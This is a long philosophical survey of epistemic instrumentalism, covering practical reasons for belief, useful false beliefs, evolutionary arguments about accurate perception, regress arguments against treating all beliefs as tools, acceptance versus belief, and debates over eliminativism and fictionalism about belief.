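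Willoughby points out that Max would offend his colleague by refusing to believe him, and might lose his respect. But this seems to give Max a reason to *say* he believes his colleague, and he could easily pretend for one conversation. The colleague would also be equally offended whether he had seen the episode himself or misheard a rumour on the bus, whereas Max has a much stronger reason to believe him if he saw it. Willoughby would do better to rely on all of Max's goals together than on the colleague's feelings.

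Critics can always describe an agent who lacks the goals that make truth useful. Suppose an idealised Max wants only to believe that the character survived. Willoughby accepts that this Max has no epistemic reason to believe his colleague, and that he isn't epistemically irrational if he believes he has no evidence of the character's death. Willoughby also doubts that evidence gives any reason to believe anything to a contented brain that has popped into existence in empty space, with no body and no goals.

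Most philosophers think that even the idealised Max has a reason to believe the truth. Willoughby attributes this view to a rule of thumb. We can treat health as good for everyone at all times and hardly ever go wrong, though a person in unbearable pain who wants only to die has no reason to exercise. Similarly, evidence matters to almost every real person almost all the time, so we have got used to treating it as if it always matters. Willoughby adds that intrinsicalists must accept a lucky coincidence. People learned to respect evidence because doing so is useful, and on the intrinsicalist's view it also happens to be valuable for an unrelated reason.

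The explanation is plausible, since we do overextend useful rules and nobody has experience with people who have just one desire. But we could give the same explanation if intrinsicalism were true, because truth's usefulness might be how we discovered that it is also valuable in itself. Similarly, most of us learned not to lie because adults punished us, but we don't conclude that the punishment is all that is wrong with lying.

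Müller and Díaz put cases like Kelly's to members of the public. In one, Nancy has no interest in the state beverage of Delaware when a reliable friend excitedly tells her that it is milk. Of 490 Americans in two surveys, 283 rejected at least one of Kelly's stipulations about such cases. Respondents most often rejected the stipulation that the character doesn't care whether her belief is true. This suggests that we find real indifference to truth hard to imagine, as Willoughby would expect.

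People who accepted that the character, Nancy, was indifferent and well informed still tended to agree that she ought to believe what she heard, with average ratings of about 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. They agreed more strongly if they also thought she *should* prefer to follow the available information. Müller and Díaz count this in favour of instrumentalists such as Steglich-Petersen, who appeal to goals that people ought to have. This is weak evidence, because an intrinsicalist would also say Nancy should prefer to follow the information.

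Dyke (2024), in *Epistemic instrumentalism and the problem of epistemic blame*, raises a newer difficulty for instrumentalists, that we sometimes rightly blame people for their beliefs. Clifford's shipowner illustrates the difficulty. His belief that his ship was seaworthy saved him the cost of repairs, eased his conscience and brought him the insurance money, so it may have served his goals very well. An instrumentalist could say that we blame him for endangering the passengers, which is a moral fault. But we would probably also criticise his reasoning, and that criticism doesn't seem to depend on what he wanted.

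### Paid to believe

Max wants to avoid a belief, but people can also want to acquire one. A patient might recover faster if she expected to recover, and a loyal friend might want to think someone innocent despite the evidence. Susanna Rinard argued in *No Exception for Belief* (2017) that the rationality of a belief depends on the same things as the rationality of anything else. If wearing a raincoat is rational whenever it has the best expected results, the same is true of holding a belief. Willoughby's more moderate view keeps reasons that come from evidence as a special class, and uses goals to explain why those reasons have any force.

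Evidentialists deny that benefits can be reasons for belief. If someone offers Ruth $1,000 to believe by noon that her train leaves at 9:40, she can't do it, however much she wants the money. Nishi Shah's explanation is that when a person asks herself whether to believe something, she ends up asking whether it is true, and the money has no bearing on that. Shah and Kelly both argue that a consideration can be a reason for believing only if someone could believe because of it. On this view, the $1,000 is a reason to *want* the belief, or to hire a hypnotist, but not a reason to believe.

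In *Believing for Practical Reasons* (2019), Rinard grants that nobody can believe something without evidence, but replies that evidence can help cause a belief without being the person's reason for holding it. Similarly, Ruth can't light a fire without oxygen, but oxygen isn't her reason for lighting it. The reply is most convincing when the evidence is mixed. A patient with even odds of recovery may dwell on the encouraging studies because hope will do her good, and come to believe that she will recover. The reply is less convincing in the case of the 9:40 train, because Ruth has no evidence to dwell on.

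Some of this dispute is about words. Suppose the hypnotist succeeds, and Ruth collects her $1,000 but misses a train, which costs her $50. Both sides can agree that hiring him was sensible and that her belief is badly supported. They disagree about whether to call the belief itself rational.

Beliefs also differ from raincoats in a practical way, because Ruth can take off a raincoat when the rain stops, but a belief stays with her and affects her later decisions. If she still believes there is a 9:40 on Thursday, she may miss an interview. A consistent pragmatist has to include all of these later harms when judging whether a false belief is worth having.

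### Fleeing from a tiger that is probably not there

A walker hears a rustle in the grass, and there is a 0.1 chance that a tiger made it. She loses 1 unit if she runs away and 100 if she is caught. If she stays, she loses 0.1 × 100 = 10 on average, so she should run. A walker who judges the danger accurately will run whenever the chance is above 0.01. So the fact that people who overestimate the danger run and survive does not show that natural selection would favour them over her.

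Suppose another walker inflates the chance to 0.9. He also runs, and loses as much by running as the first walker does. Later, someone offers each of them an even bet of 10 that there was a tiger. The second walker accepts because he expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. Since the true chance is 0.1, he loses 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 on average. The table also includes an occasion when running would mean abandoning a week's food, a loss of 20.

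| Decision | Average result with a credence of 0.1 | Average result with a credence of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Run, at a cost of 1, or stay | Runs: −1 | Runs: −1 |
| Take an even bet of 10 on the tiger | Declines: 0 | Accepts: −8 |
| Run, at a cost of 20, or stay | Stays: −10 | Runs: −20 |

The exaggeration never helps him here, and it hurts him as soon as he uses the belief for something else. Exaggeration would help a creature that couldn't weigh stakes and ran only when it thought a tiger was more likely than not to be there. With an accurate credence, it would stay and lose 10 on average, but with an inflated one, it would run and lose only 1. Overestimating danger can therefore be useful when it corrects for another defect.

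In *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett looked for false beliefs that natural selection had favoured for their own effects. They excluded delusions and other beliefs that result from a malfunction, as well as false beliefs that help only by luck. They also excluded cases explicable as a sensible policy of action that doesn't commit the agent to a false belief, such as running from a possible tiger.

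Of the candidates they examined, they thought only positive illusions qualified. These are people's tendencies to think somewhat too well of themselves, their prospects and their control over events. Such beliefs might improve health or keep someone working at a hard task. Like the belief of James's train passengers, they may help make themselves true, since a person who overrates her chances may improve them. But an illusion that helps someone persevere could also lead her to lend money to a doomed business, so its value depends on which decisions it influences.

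Inaccurate perception can also be useful. In a comment on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019), a reader recalls Christopher Peacocke's example of a prey animal that sees a predator 30 feet away as only 20 feet away, and survives because it flees sooner. Like the walker, the animal could do equally well by judging the distance correctly and fleeing at 30 feet. The reader also mentions a 2019 paper in which Adrienne Prettyman describes real inaccuracies in human spatial vision that help people tell things apart. These are harder to dismiss, because a visual system with limited resources may have to distort some features to make others stand out.

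### Frogs with one goal and frogs with several

The psychologist Donald Hoffman thinks such distortion is typical. Hoffman and Singh (2012) quote a textbook's summary of the standard view in their field, that vision is useful "precisely because it is so accurate", and argue against it. Hoffman compares what we see to the icons on a computer desktop. A folder icon helps people find their files but reveals nothing about where the computer stores them.

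*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), which Hoffman co-wrote, supports this view with a theorem comparing two strategies. One is to estimate the true state of the world and act on that estimate. The other is to choose whatever has the highest expected payoff without making such an estimate, and it does better. But the "truth" strategy in the theorem uses only the single most probable state, like the creature that ignores a tiger because there probably isn't one. The walker with an accurate credence of 0.1 takes every possibility into account, so her choice already has the highest expected payoff. The theorem gives good grounds for not acting on a best guess alone, but it doesn't show that accurate credences are a disadvantage.

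An example in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) illustrates Hoffman's separate argument about limited perception. A frog lays its eggs in brackish pools, and they hatch only if the water is neither too fresh nor too salty. The pools are numbered from 1 (freshest) to 11 (saltiest), and laying eggs in them is worth 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0 respectively. The frog can see only two colours. If one colour marks pools 4 to 8 and the other marks the rest, a frog that picks the better colour gets 17.6 on average. If the colours instead separate pools 1 to 5 from pools 6 to 11, it gets at most 11 on average. Colours that separate good pools from bad ones are therefore more useful to this frog than colours that separate fresher pools from saltier ones.

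Suppose that besides laying eggs, a frog eats larvae, which are most nutritious in fresh water, and has to avoid a parasite that can't tolerate salt. As the water gets saltier, the value of a pool falls linearly from 20 to 0 when the frog is hungry and rises linearly from 0 to 20 when it is avoiding the parasite.

| Goal | Colours mean "good" and "bad" for eggs | Colours mean "fresher" and "saltier" |
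|---|---|---|
| Laying eggs | 17.6 | 11 |
| Finding larvae | 10 | 16 |
| Avoiding the parasite | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 37.6 | 42 |

The colours that were best for eggs don't help with the other two goals, because a "bad" pool may be either very fresh or very salty. The colours that follow the order of the pools help with all three goals, though never perfectly.

Berke and colleagues tested this idea by simulating evolution. Each simulation began with 1,000 agents that saw 11 resources in two randomly assigned colours. Every agent made 100 choices among resources, always knowing which task it faced, and the more successful agents had more offspring. Offspring inherited their parent's colour assignments, with occasional mutations. An agent could choose differently for different tasks, but it couldn't change how it saw the resources. Berke and colleagues called an agent's perception veridical,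 or accurate, if a single point on the scale separated the two colours.

After 1,500 generations, accurate perception was the most common kind in 8% of simulations with one task, 12% with five, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000. The number of tasks mattered less when the tasks were very different. With just two tasks, accurate perception won in all the simulations when their payoffs barely overlapped, and in 91% when they had about half their payoffs in common. The random starting colours were accurate only about 1% of the time, so accuracy had no head start.

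These agents are accurate only in a limited sense, since they can see only whether there is more or less of something. The result also depends on perception staying the same when goals change. If pools looked a different colour to a frog whenever it got hungry, its perception could be distorted differently for each goal. Berke and colleagues note that psychologists disagree about whether perception is this stable, though a familiar illusion usually looks the same however much we know about it.

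Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, proves a general version of the result. Suppose that two states of the world, with probabilities *a* and *b*, look the same to an animal and that nothing else looks like them. The resulting error in its estimates of what things are worth is

*ab* / (*a* + *b*) × (the average squared difference in value between the two states),

where the average runs over all the animal's tasks, weighted by how often they arise or how much they matter. Take the freshest and the saltiest pool, each with a probability of 1/11. For a frog that only lays eggs, both are worth 0, so confusing them costs nothing. For a frog with all three goals in equal measure, the squared differences are 0, 400 and 400. Their average is about 267, and the error is 267/22, or about 12.

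According to Dalla Riva, selection therefore favours perception that preserves exactly the distinctions an animal's tasks require, as far as its capacity allows. Hoffman's result is the special case in which the animal has a single task. This partly supports the instrumentalist, because accuracy survives only where it is useful, but it also undermines the suggestion that what is useful generally differs from what is true. Beliefs serve even more goals than perceptions do. In Evans's example, someone could use a belief about poison to protect her family or to get out of an appointment, and a distortion that helped with one of these goals would probably hinder the other.

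What evolution favours doesn't settle what anyone has reason to believe. Kate Nolfi has argued that beliefs should follow the evidence because that best fulfils their evolved function of guiding action. Willoughby replies that human bodies evolved to store fat, but people who have plenty to eat and want a long life needn't care about that function. If evolution had given Max a tendency to trust his colleagues, he could still ask why he should follow it.

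### Winning

Writers on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality, have debated the same question using the slogan "rationalists should win." In *Rationality is Systematized Winning* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, explained the slogan as a warning against calling a way of thinking reasonable when it predictably leaves people worse off. Taken literally, this seems to imply that people should hold any false belief that makes them better off.

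In *Dark Arts of Rationality* (2014), Nate Soares defended some useful false beliefs and recommended deliberately keeping beliefs in separate compartments. A person working on a hard problem might let herself believe that nothing is beyond her grasp, while knowing in another frame of mind that this is false. The technique resembles the fragmented storage that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum use to explain Juliet, except that the person separates the beliefs on purpose.

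Yudkowsky had already argued against this in *Doublethink* (2007). To choose a false belief for its benefits, a person first has to work out accurately when it would help and what harm it would do, and by then she knows that it is false. Keeping the false belief in a separate mental compartment may get around this psychological difficulty, and Soares reported that this worked for him. But his method is safe only if a person uses her accurate beliefs to decide when to rely on the false one. Someone who believed that nothing was beyond her grasp while choosing which cliff to climb might choose one she could not climb.

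## Whether an agent can reason without holding anything true

If a useful false belief is safe only when a person also relies on accurate ones, there is an objection to anyone who says that beliefs are *all* tools:

1. To use a belief as a tool for some goal, a person must judge that relying on it serves that goal.
2. She either holds this judgement true or uses it as a tool too.
3. If she holds it true, then at least one of her beliefs is more than a tool to her.
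4. If she uses it as a tool, she must make a further judgement, that relying on *it* serves her goal, and she either holds that true or uses it as a tool.
5. Nobody can make an endless series of judgements, so anyone who uses beliefs as tools holds something true.

### A map that gets distances wrong

Ruth is visiting London and wants to go from Paddington to Covent Garden. The Underground map, based on Harry Beck's 1931 design, straightens the lines and evens out the gaps between stations. It doesn't show that Leicester Square and Covent Garden are only about 260 metres apart, while Chesham is more than six kilometres from the next station. Ruth knows that the map distorts distance, so she doesn't use it to decide whether to walk. She uses it to find out that she can take the Bakerloo line to Piccadilly Circus and change to the Piccadilly line.

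Ruth holds part of the map true, even though she may seem only to be using it, because she takes it to be right about which lines stop where. Otherwise she would have no more reason to follow it than to follow the pattern on the train seats.

If she says that she doesn't hold even this true, and goes along with the map's connections only because doing so has always got her where she wanted to go, then she holds it true that doing so has worked, and she expects it to work again. If she says she goes along with *that* only because it is useful, she is making another claim about the results of going along with something.

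"Holding true" is too strong for some cases. If a friend lends Ruth a map from 1995, she may be only 80% confident that the connections it shows are still right. Her credence is still an estimate of how things are and can be accurate or inaccurate. So the conclusion should be that a person who uses beliefs as tools must take some things to be true *or likely*.

### Achilles' notebook

One reply is that people use tools out of habit. A regular passenger changes trains at Piccadilly Circus without first judging that it would serve her goals. Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* gives a general reason to expect this. If every intelligent act had to follow from thinking about how to do it, then that thinking, which people can also do intelligently or stupidly, would have to follow from more thinking, and nobody would ever act.

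Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) makes a similar point about inference. The Tortoise accepts two premises from a proof in Euclid:

(A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.

(B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

The Tortoise challenges Achilles to make him accept the conclusion (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to accept that (C) if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, has Achilles write C in his notebook, and still doesn't accept Z. Achilles then asks him to accept that (D) if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later Achilles is still writing, and the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps.

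Philosophers usually conclude that someone who infers Z from A and B doesn't need C as an extra premise. She only has to draw the conclusion, which is a skill people learn, like riding a bicycle. Ruth can likewise rely on the map without judging that relying on it will work. The objection's claim that using a belief always requires a further judgement is therefore false, and the regress need not start.

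But habit replaces only C. The Tortoise accepts A and B throughout, and without them there would be nothing to infer Z from. Similarly, Ruth's habit of drawing conclusions lets her form a plan from two pieces of information, that the Bakerloo line stops at Piccadilly Circus and that the Piccadilly line goes from there to Covent Garden, but the habit doesn't supply that information.

Someone could answer that having this information is just another habit, but it would then be a very flexible one. Ruth will direct a tourist to Covent Garden, find another route if the Bakerloo line closes, and be astonished if there is no Piccadilly line platform where she changes. Peirce would have called such a habit a belief. If she had only a fixed routine of getting off at the sixth stop, she would be more like Evans's rat, and it would be odd to say she was using a *belief* as a tool. So habit can end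 the regress, but an agent with habits as flexible as Ruth's already takes some things to be the case.

### Accepting without believing

Another reply is that people can reason from premises they merely accept. To accept a claim is to use it as a premise for some purpose, whether or not one believes it. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that scientists can accept a theory without believing it is true. Van Fraassen (2001) gives light as an example of something unobservable, whose reality one can be agnostic about. An engineer might use the theory of light to design a lens and have no opinion on whether anything travels through the glass. Van Fraassen admits that much of his view could look like a corollary of Dewey's instrumentalism, though he says he would not be happy to end up with that position.

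Around 1990, L. Jonathan Cohen and Michael Bratman drew similar distinctions between belief and acceptance in everyday reasoning. For Cohen, believing something means being disposed to *feel* that it is true, while accepting it means adopting a policy of reasoning from it. A lawyer can accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of the trial, whatever she feels. In one of Bratman's examples, someone planning a building project assumes that the cost will be at the top of the estimated range, because running out of money would be a disaster. If a friend offered a prize for the closest guess at the final cost, the planner would guess lower.

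Horwich, in *On the Nature and Norms of Theoretical Commitment* (1991), objects that fully accepting a theory is the same as believing it. The engineer uses the theory of light to make predictions, draws conclusions from it, revises it when experiments contradict it, and relies on it in deciding what to do. If psychologists tried to define belief in a theory, they would probably list the same things. In that case, someone who accepts the theory for every purpose but says she doesn't believe it has misdescribed herself.

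Patrick Maher defends van Fraassen in *Acceptance without Belief* (1990). Van Fraassen identifies belief with subjective probability, or credence, and Maher says that someone can accept a theory without thinking it highly probable. A physicist may use a theory in all her work and still suspect that it is false in some detail, as most earlier theories turned out to be.

Horwich and Maher disagree partly about how much "full" acceptance includes. If it includes being ready to bet on the theory at long odds, a person who fully accepts the theory gives it a high probability. If it doesn't, she won't rely on the theory for at least one purpose, and her acceptance is limited in the same way as the planner's. Cohen could insist that she might still not feel that the theory is true, but this would make no obvious difference to her reasoning.

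Neither kind of acceptance lets an agent reason without holding anything true. Limited acceptance depends on beliefs that set its limits. The planner takes the highest figure for granted because she believes that it is possible and that going over budget would ruin her. As Maher notes, van Fraassen's engineer still has to believe that the theory is right about what people can observe, such as where a bright spot will appear on a screen. Unlimited acceptance does everything in reasoning that belief does, and a person is likewise wrong if what she accepts is false.

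In *Psychological fictionalism, and the threat of fictionalist suicide* (2013), Richard Joyce considers replacing all belief with acceptance. We would then accept but not believe that gold has the atomic number 79, that Napoleon lost at Waterloo and that 84 comes after 83. Joyce doesn't find this incoherent, but says that acceptance would no longer be a special attitude for special cases.

Scientists tend to believe the theories they work with, according to *Is Scientific Theory Commitment Doxastic or Practical* (2003). If they didn't, the rest of us might be unwise to believe what they tell us. Peirce, who said in 1898 that belief has no place in science, would have had to explain why his readers should trust scientific results.

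### Which kind of instrumentalist should worry

A dispositionalist can accept everything in the argument so far. Its conclusion is that Ruth must hold something true, which leaves open what holding something true consists in. If it consists in a pattern of readiness to act, think and feel, then the regress ends in that pattern, and the argument doesn't establish whether Ruth also has an inner record of the Underground.

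The argument does count against one view about what makes beliefs good, that a person should take as true whatever serves her goals. Ruth can't follow this advice for all her beliefs at once, because she needs a view about what serves her goals in order to follow it. She also can't choose that view for its usefulness without a further view about what is useful.

An instrumentalist can avoid this problem by judging Ruth's beliefs from the outside, as James did in 1909. On this version, her belief about the Piccadilly line is good because it gets her to Covent Garden, but she doesn't have to think of it that way. The regress never starts, because she isn't choosing her beliefs by their usefulness.

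### Deciding to believe

Even a committed instrumentalist has trouble treating her own beliefs as tools. The British philosopher Bernard Williams tried to explain why in *Deciding to Believe*, an essay from the early 1970s. Suppose Ruth could make herself believe at will that the last train hasn't left. She would know that she could have done this whether or not it had left. Williams argued that she couldn't then regard the result as a belief, because she would have no reason to think it represented how things are.

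Jonathan Bennett later imagined a community, the Credamites, whose members can form beliefs at will but instantly forget having done so. A Credamite in Ruth's position would just find herself thinking that there was still a train. If the story is coherent, forming a belief at will is possible in principle. But it still seems impossible to go on believing something while seeing it as a belief one chose without regard to its truth.

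Philosophers call a related feature of belief *transparency*. Once Ruth has settled whether there is a 9:40 train, she has also settled whether to believe there is one. This is why she couldn't believe in the train in exchange for $1,000.

In *Doxastic Deliberation*, Shah and Velleman (2005) explain transparency by a standard that is part of the concept of belief. Believing, assuming and imagining all involve regarding something as true in some sense, but only a belief is correct if and only if it is true. Someone who asks whether to *believe* that the train has left is already applying this standard, so she checks the timetable. People don't apply it to assumptions made for the sake of argument, so they can make those as they please.

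Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2019), in *The transparent failure of norms*, doubt that a standard can explain this. People often recognise a standard and ignore it, as drivers do when they knowingly exceed the speed limit. But Ruth can't decide to believe that the train is still there when she knows it has left. Shah and Velleman could say that anyone who ignored this standard would no longer be deliberating about belief, but the objection has some force, because a rule that people can't knowingly break looks more like a fact about how belief works than a standard. Munroe offers a psychological explanation in *Why Can't We Believe What We Want*, on which the mind has no built-in difference between a representation it is committed to and one it is merely entertaining, so it has to work out which is which. How it does this is supposed to explain why we can imagine things at will but not believe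 them.

Moore's paradox gives another reason to think that believing something differs from finding the belief useful. G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is," although this could easily be true. The absurdity disappears if we change the person or the tense. "It is raining, but Ruth doesn't believe it" is fine, and so is "It was raining, but I didn't believe it." Compare two other remarks that Ruth might make:

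"I believe that my train leaves at 9:40, but it doesn't."

"It would be useful for me to believe that my train leaves at 9:40, but it doesn't."

The first is as absurd as Moore's sentence, but the second makes sense, and Ruth could say it to the person offering her $1,000 for the belief. So from her point of view, believing that the train leaves at 9:40 can't be the same as judging that the belief would be useful.

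These facts are compatible with the claim that beliefs are valuable only for what they help people do. A fuel gauge would be useless if the driver could move the needle by wishing. An instrumentalist can say that beliefs likewise serve our goals so well because we can't adjust them to suit our wishes. But a driver who understands this still has to take the gauge to be right when she decides whether to stop for petrol.

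### Cognitive suicide

Eliminativists deny that anyone has ever believed anything. In *Saving Belief* (1987), Baker warned that this view threatens "cognitive suicide". If there are no beliefs, nobody believes eliminativism, for good reasons or otherwise, and it is unclear how anybody could sincerely assert it. In *Yes, Eliminative Materialism Is Self-Defeating* (2020), Slagle argues that a person can't even contemplate eliminativism privately without using the categories it rejects.

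Patricia Churchland answered this type of objection in 1981 with a parody about vitalism, the old theory that living things contain a vital spirit. A vitalist might say that anyone who denies the existence of vital spirit refutes herself, because if she were right, she would have no vital spirit and so would be dead and unable to argue. The mistake is to assume that being alive requires vital spirit, which is what she denies. Similarly, an eliminativist denies that asserting something requires belief. Joyce thinks the parody succeeds, and Tümkaya concludes that eliminativism survives most of the criticisms of it.

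The parody shows that eliminativists needn't contradict themselves. But biologists can say a lot about what being alive consists in without mentioning vital spirit, while nobody can yet say what it is to assert something sincerely, or to change one's mind because of an argument, without mentioning belief or something very like it. Joyce concedes that it is "quite literally, hard to say" what goes on when someone accepts an argument, because it involves brain states we have no ordinary words for.

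If neuroscientists one day describe these states, some of the states will have to guide what a person says and does, change in response to evidence, and count as mistaken when they don't match the world. Without such states, the eliminativist couldn't distinguish accepting her theory from reciting it. She might refuse to call them beliefs, but a person who had them would be holding something true in the sense the regress argument requires.

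### What the interpreter expects

People who say that ascribing beliefs is only a way of predicting behaviour face a similar problem, because the person making the predictions seems to have beliefs too. Dennett answered that Ruth's husband has beliefs as long as ascribing them *would* predict his behaviour, even if nobody does so.

A hard instrumentalist, who says that there are no beliefs and that ascribing them is merely useful, can't give that answer. When Ruth's husband predicts that she will be out of the door by quarter to nine, he puts the coffee on at half past eight. He takes his prediction to be true while he acts on it. He can say that his expectation is also just a useful way of describing him, but then somebody has to find that description useful, and that person will have expectations too.

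### Pretending that people have beliefs

Fictionalists, who treat talk of belief as a useful fiction, face a more direct version of the charge, and Joyce explains why Churchland's parody doesn't protect them. Eliminativists say only that there are no beliefs, and their critics find the contradiction in the act of saying it. Fictionalists also recommend that we *make-believe* that people have beliefs, and make-believe seems to be one of the mental states they deny. The apparent contradiction is therefore in the content of their theory. Fictionalism about numbers doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't deny that mental states exist.

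Joyce's solution uses an analogy with witchcraft. The women accused of witchcraft may all have had something in common, such as being a threat to powerful men, but that wouldn't make them witches. Likewise, there may be a distinctive brain state, B, that Mary is in when we say that she believes something, even if B doesn't deserve the name "belief". There may be another state, M, that she is in when we say that she is making believe. The fictionalist can then recommend that we take state M, rather than B, towards the sentence "Mary believes that it is raining." Since nobody has a good vocabulary for these states, the fictionalist may keep using the familiar words as shorthand, as an anthropologist might call an object "tapu" without thinking that anything is tapu.

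Joyce admits that this translation doesn't preserve the original theory. Taken literally, the original recommends an attitude that, by its own account, nobody can have, so only something in the same spirit remains. The new theory also concedes a good deal to the realist, because states B and M have to differ in their effects. Joyce says that people typically drop their make-believe in favour of belief "when push comes to shove". Mrs Lincoln, for example, stopped being absorbed in the play when John Wilkes Booth fired his gun. State B therefore has to be the one that people fall back on when it matters, which is a large part of what we wanted from belief.

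Toon, in *Fictionalism and intentionality*, replies that fictionalists need only *pretence*, not make-believe. Toon regards pretence as a public activity with rules, like putting on a play. An actor playing the inspector in J. B. Priestley's *An Inspector Calls* at the end of a long tour may be thinking about his weekend and imagining nothing about inspectors, but he is still pretending to be one.

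Toon also grants that sentences and maps have content, and denies only that people have anything similar in their heads. Many philosophers explain what a sentence means by what speakers intend their hearers to believe. Toon can't do this, because much of what people believe depends on what they are disposed to say, so the explanation would be circular. Meaning has to come instead from social rules about how to use words, as a screwdriver's purpose comes from a practice of turning screws. Toon says fictionalism doesn't itself provide such a theory of meaning, and describes his view as incomplete rather than incoherent.

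The actor is a good example of pretending without imagining, but he also has to keep track of where he is. If real smoke filled the theatre, he would stop being an inspector and run. Toon can say that his readiness to run is part of a pattern of behaviour and doesn't require an inner sentence about smoke. This is a consistent answer, but it is also the dispositionalist's account of what it is to believe that there is a fire. (Toon is happy to say that such patterns are real, so the disagreement with Dennett and Schwitzgebel is mostly about how our *talk* of belief works.)

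Parent (2024), in *Ontology After Folk Psychology; or, Why Eliminativists Should Be Mental Fictionalists*, distinguishes kinds of sentence instead of kinds of attitude. On this proposal, "Ruth believes that her train has left" has an unspoken prefix like "according to the story", whereas "neurons carry electrical signals" has none. The eliminativist can then separate what she says within the fiction from what she asserts outright. But the distinction helps her only if she reasons differently with the two kinds of sentence, for example by expecting to find neurons in a brain but not beliefs.

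### Kozak's argument from rationality

So far, the arguments show that a reasoner has to take some things to be true, but not that doing so is an inner state with effects. Kozak, in *Why Should We Be Realists About Beliefs?* (2025), tries to establish this as well. He starts from norms of rationality, the rules that people have to follow to count as rational. His main example is the rule called *modus tollens*: from "if *p* then *q*" and "not *q*", infer "not *p*". In outline, his premises are these:

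1. We should accept that whatever our best theories require is real.
2. Our best theories of reasoning require beliefs, because they can't otherwise explain how norms of rationality apply to what people do.
3. Norms of rationality influence how people reason.
4. They can do this only if beliefs have effects and have stable contents that we can tell apart.

Kozak concludes that beliefs exist, have effects and have definite contents. The first two premises follow W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam's argument that numbers exist because physics can't do without them. On their own, these premises don't conflict with Posłajko's view that beliefs exist but aren't real causes. The other two are meant to show that beliefs are real causes.

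To support them, Kozak borrows from the German psychologist Wilhelm Wundt, who argued in 1880 that rules for behaviour need a basis in facts about what is possible. For example, a law that required drivers to travel faster than light could not bind them. Wundt inferred that logic, which tells people how to reason, must be based on psychology. Kozak doesn't endorse that conclusion, but he keeps the idea that if logical rules apply to human reasoning, there must be some way for them to enter into the mind's causal workings.

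Kozak then argues that a causal explanation of reasoning can have no gaps. Suppose Ruth believes that if the Piccadilly line is running, the indicator board is lit. She sees that the board is dark and concludes that the line isn't running. Before she drew the conclusion, she had certain attitudes, which for Kozak include accepting *modus tollens*. Afterwards she had the same attitudes plus a new belief. Unless something supernatural happened, the earlier attitudes must have helped cause the new belief. The contents of those attitudes must also be stable. If she accepted *modus tollens* at noon and its opposite at one o'clock, nobody could say that she was following a rule.

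Kozak discusses the objection that people are not logical. In Kozak's version of a famous experiment by Peter Wason, people see four cards, each with a number on one side and a colour on the other. The visible faces are 3, 8, blue and red. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with an even number on one side is blue on the other. The answer is the 8 and the red card, because an even number behind the red would break the rule. In Wason's original study, fewer than 10% of people answered correctly. Kozak replies that the argument needs only some people to follow some norms some of the time, and a few did get it right.

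In the same issue of Studia Semiotyczne, Posłajko grants that the argument seems sound in its structure, so he rejects its conclusion by denying that norms of rationality causally influence behaviour. He distinguishes between a norm being *in force*, so that people can judge each other by it, and people being able to decide to follow it. English speakers correct each other's grammar, but few ever decided to follow the rules of English. In Posłajko's view, people pick up ways of reasoning through unconscious processes that involve no intentions. Others criticise the results, and further unconscious processes sometimes lead to improvement. He admits that it may be "a high price" to deny that anyone can intentionally adopt a norm of rationality.

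He also appeals to the *adoption problem*, a current debate about whether anyone can adopt a logic. Someone who starts following a rule of logic because they have accepted it must apply it to particular cases, which already takes logic. This is the same point the Tortoise's case makes, and it does undermine one part of Kozak's account. Kozak lists Ruth's acceptance of *modus tollens* among the attitudes that cause her conclusion, but the Tortoise accepted every rule Achilles wrote down and still inferred nothing.

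But Kozak can drop that part and keep the rest. Even if Ruth has never thought about *modus tollens*, her beliefs about the board and the line seem to cause her conclusion. Posłajko's remarks about adopting norms don't address this. He has to rely on his more general claim that the states that cause behaviour don't do so because of their contents.

The dispute therefore depends on whether norms influence reasoning through what people think. Posłajko denies that they do, but this is hard to accept. The adoption problem concerns the most basic rules, which people need in order to apply any others. It leaves open whether someone who can already reason can adopt a less basic rule. A student who gets Wason's test wrong may learn to look for cards that could break the rule, decide to do so in future, and turn over the right cards next time.

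Posłajko would presumably say that an unconscious process led from the lesson to her choice of cards. But she could have learned the same thing from a lecture in Polish, a diagram in an English textbook or a friend's explanation, which have almost nothing in common except their content. If they would all lead her to turn over the red card, the simplest explanation is that each would put her in a state with that content, and that the state affects what she does. This explanation doesn't require a separate inner sentence about cards, and Kozak himself says a dispositionalist could accept his argument.
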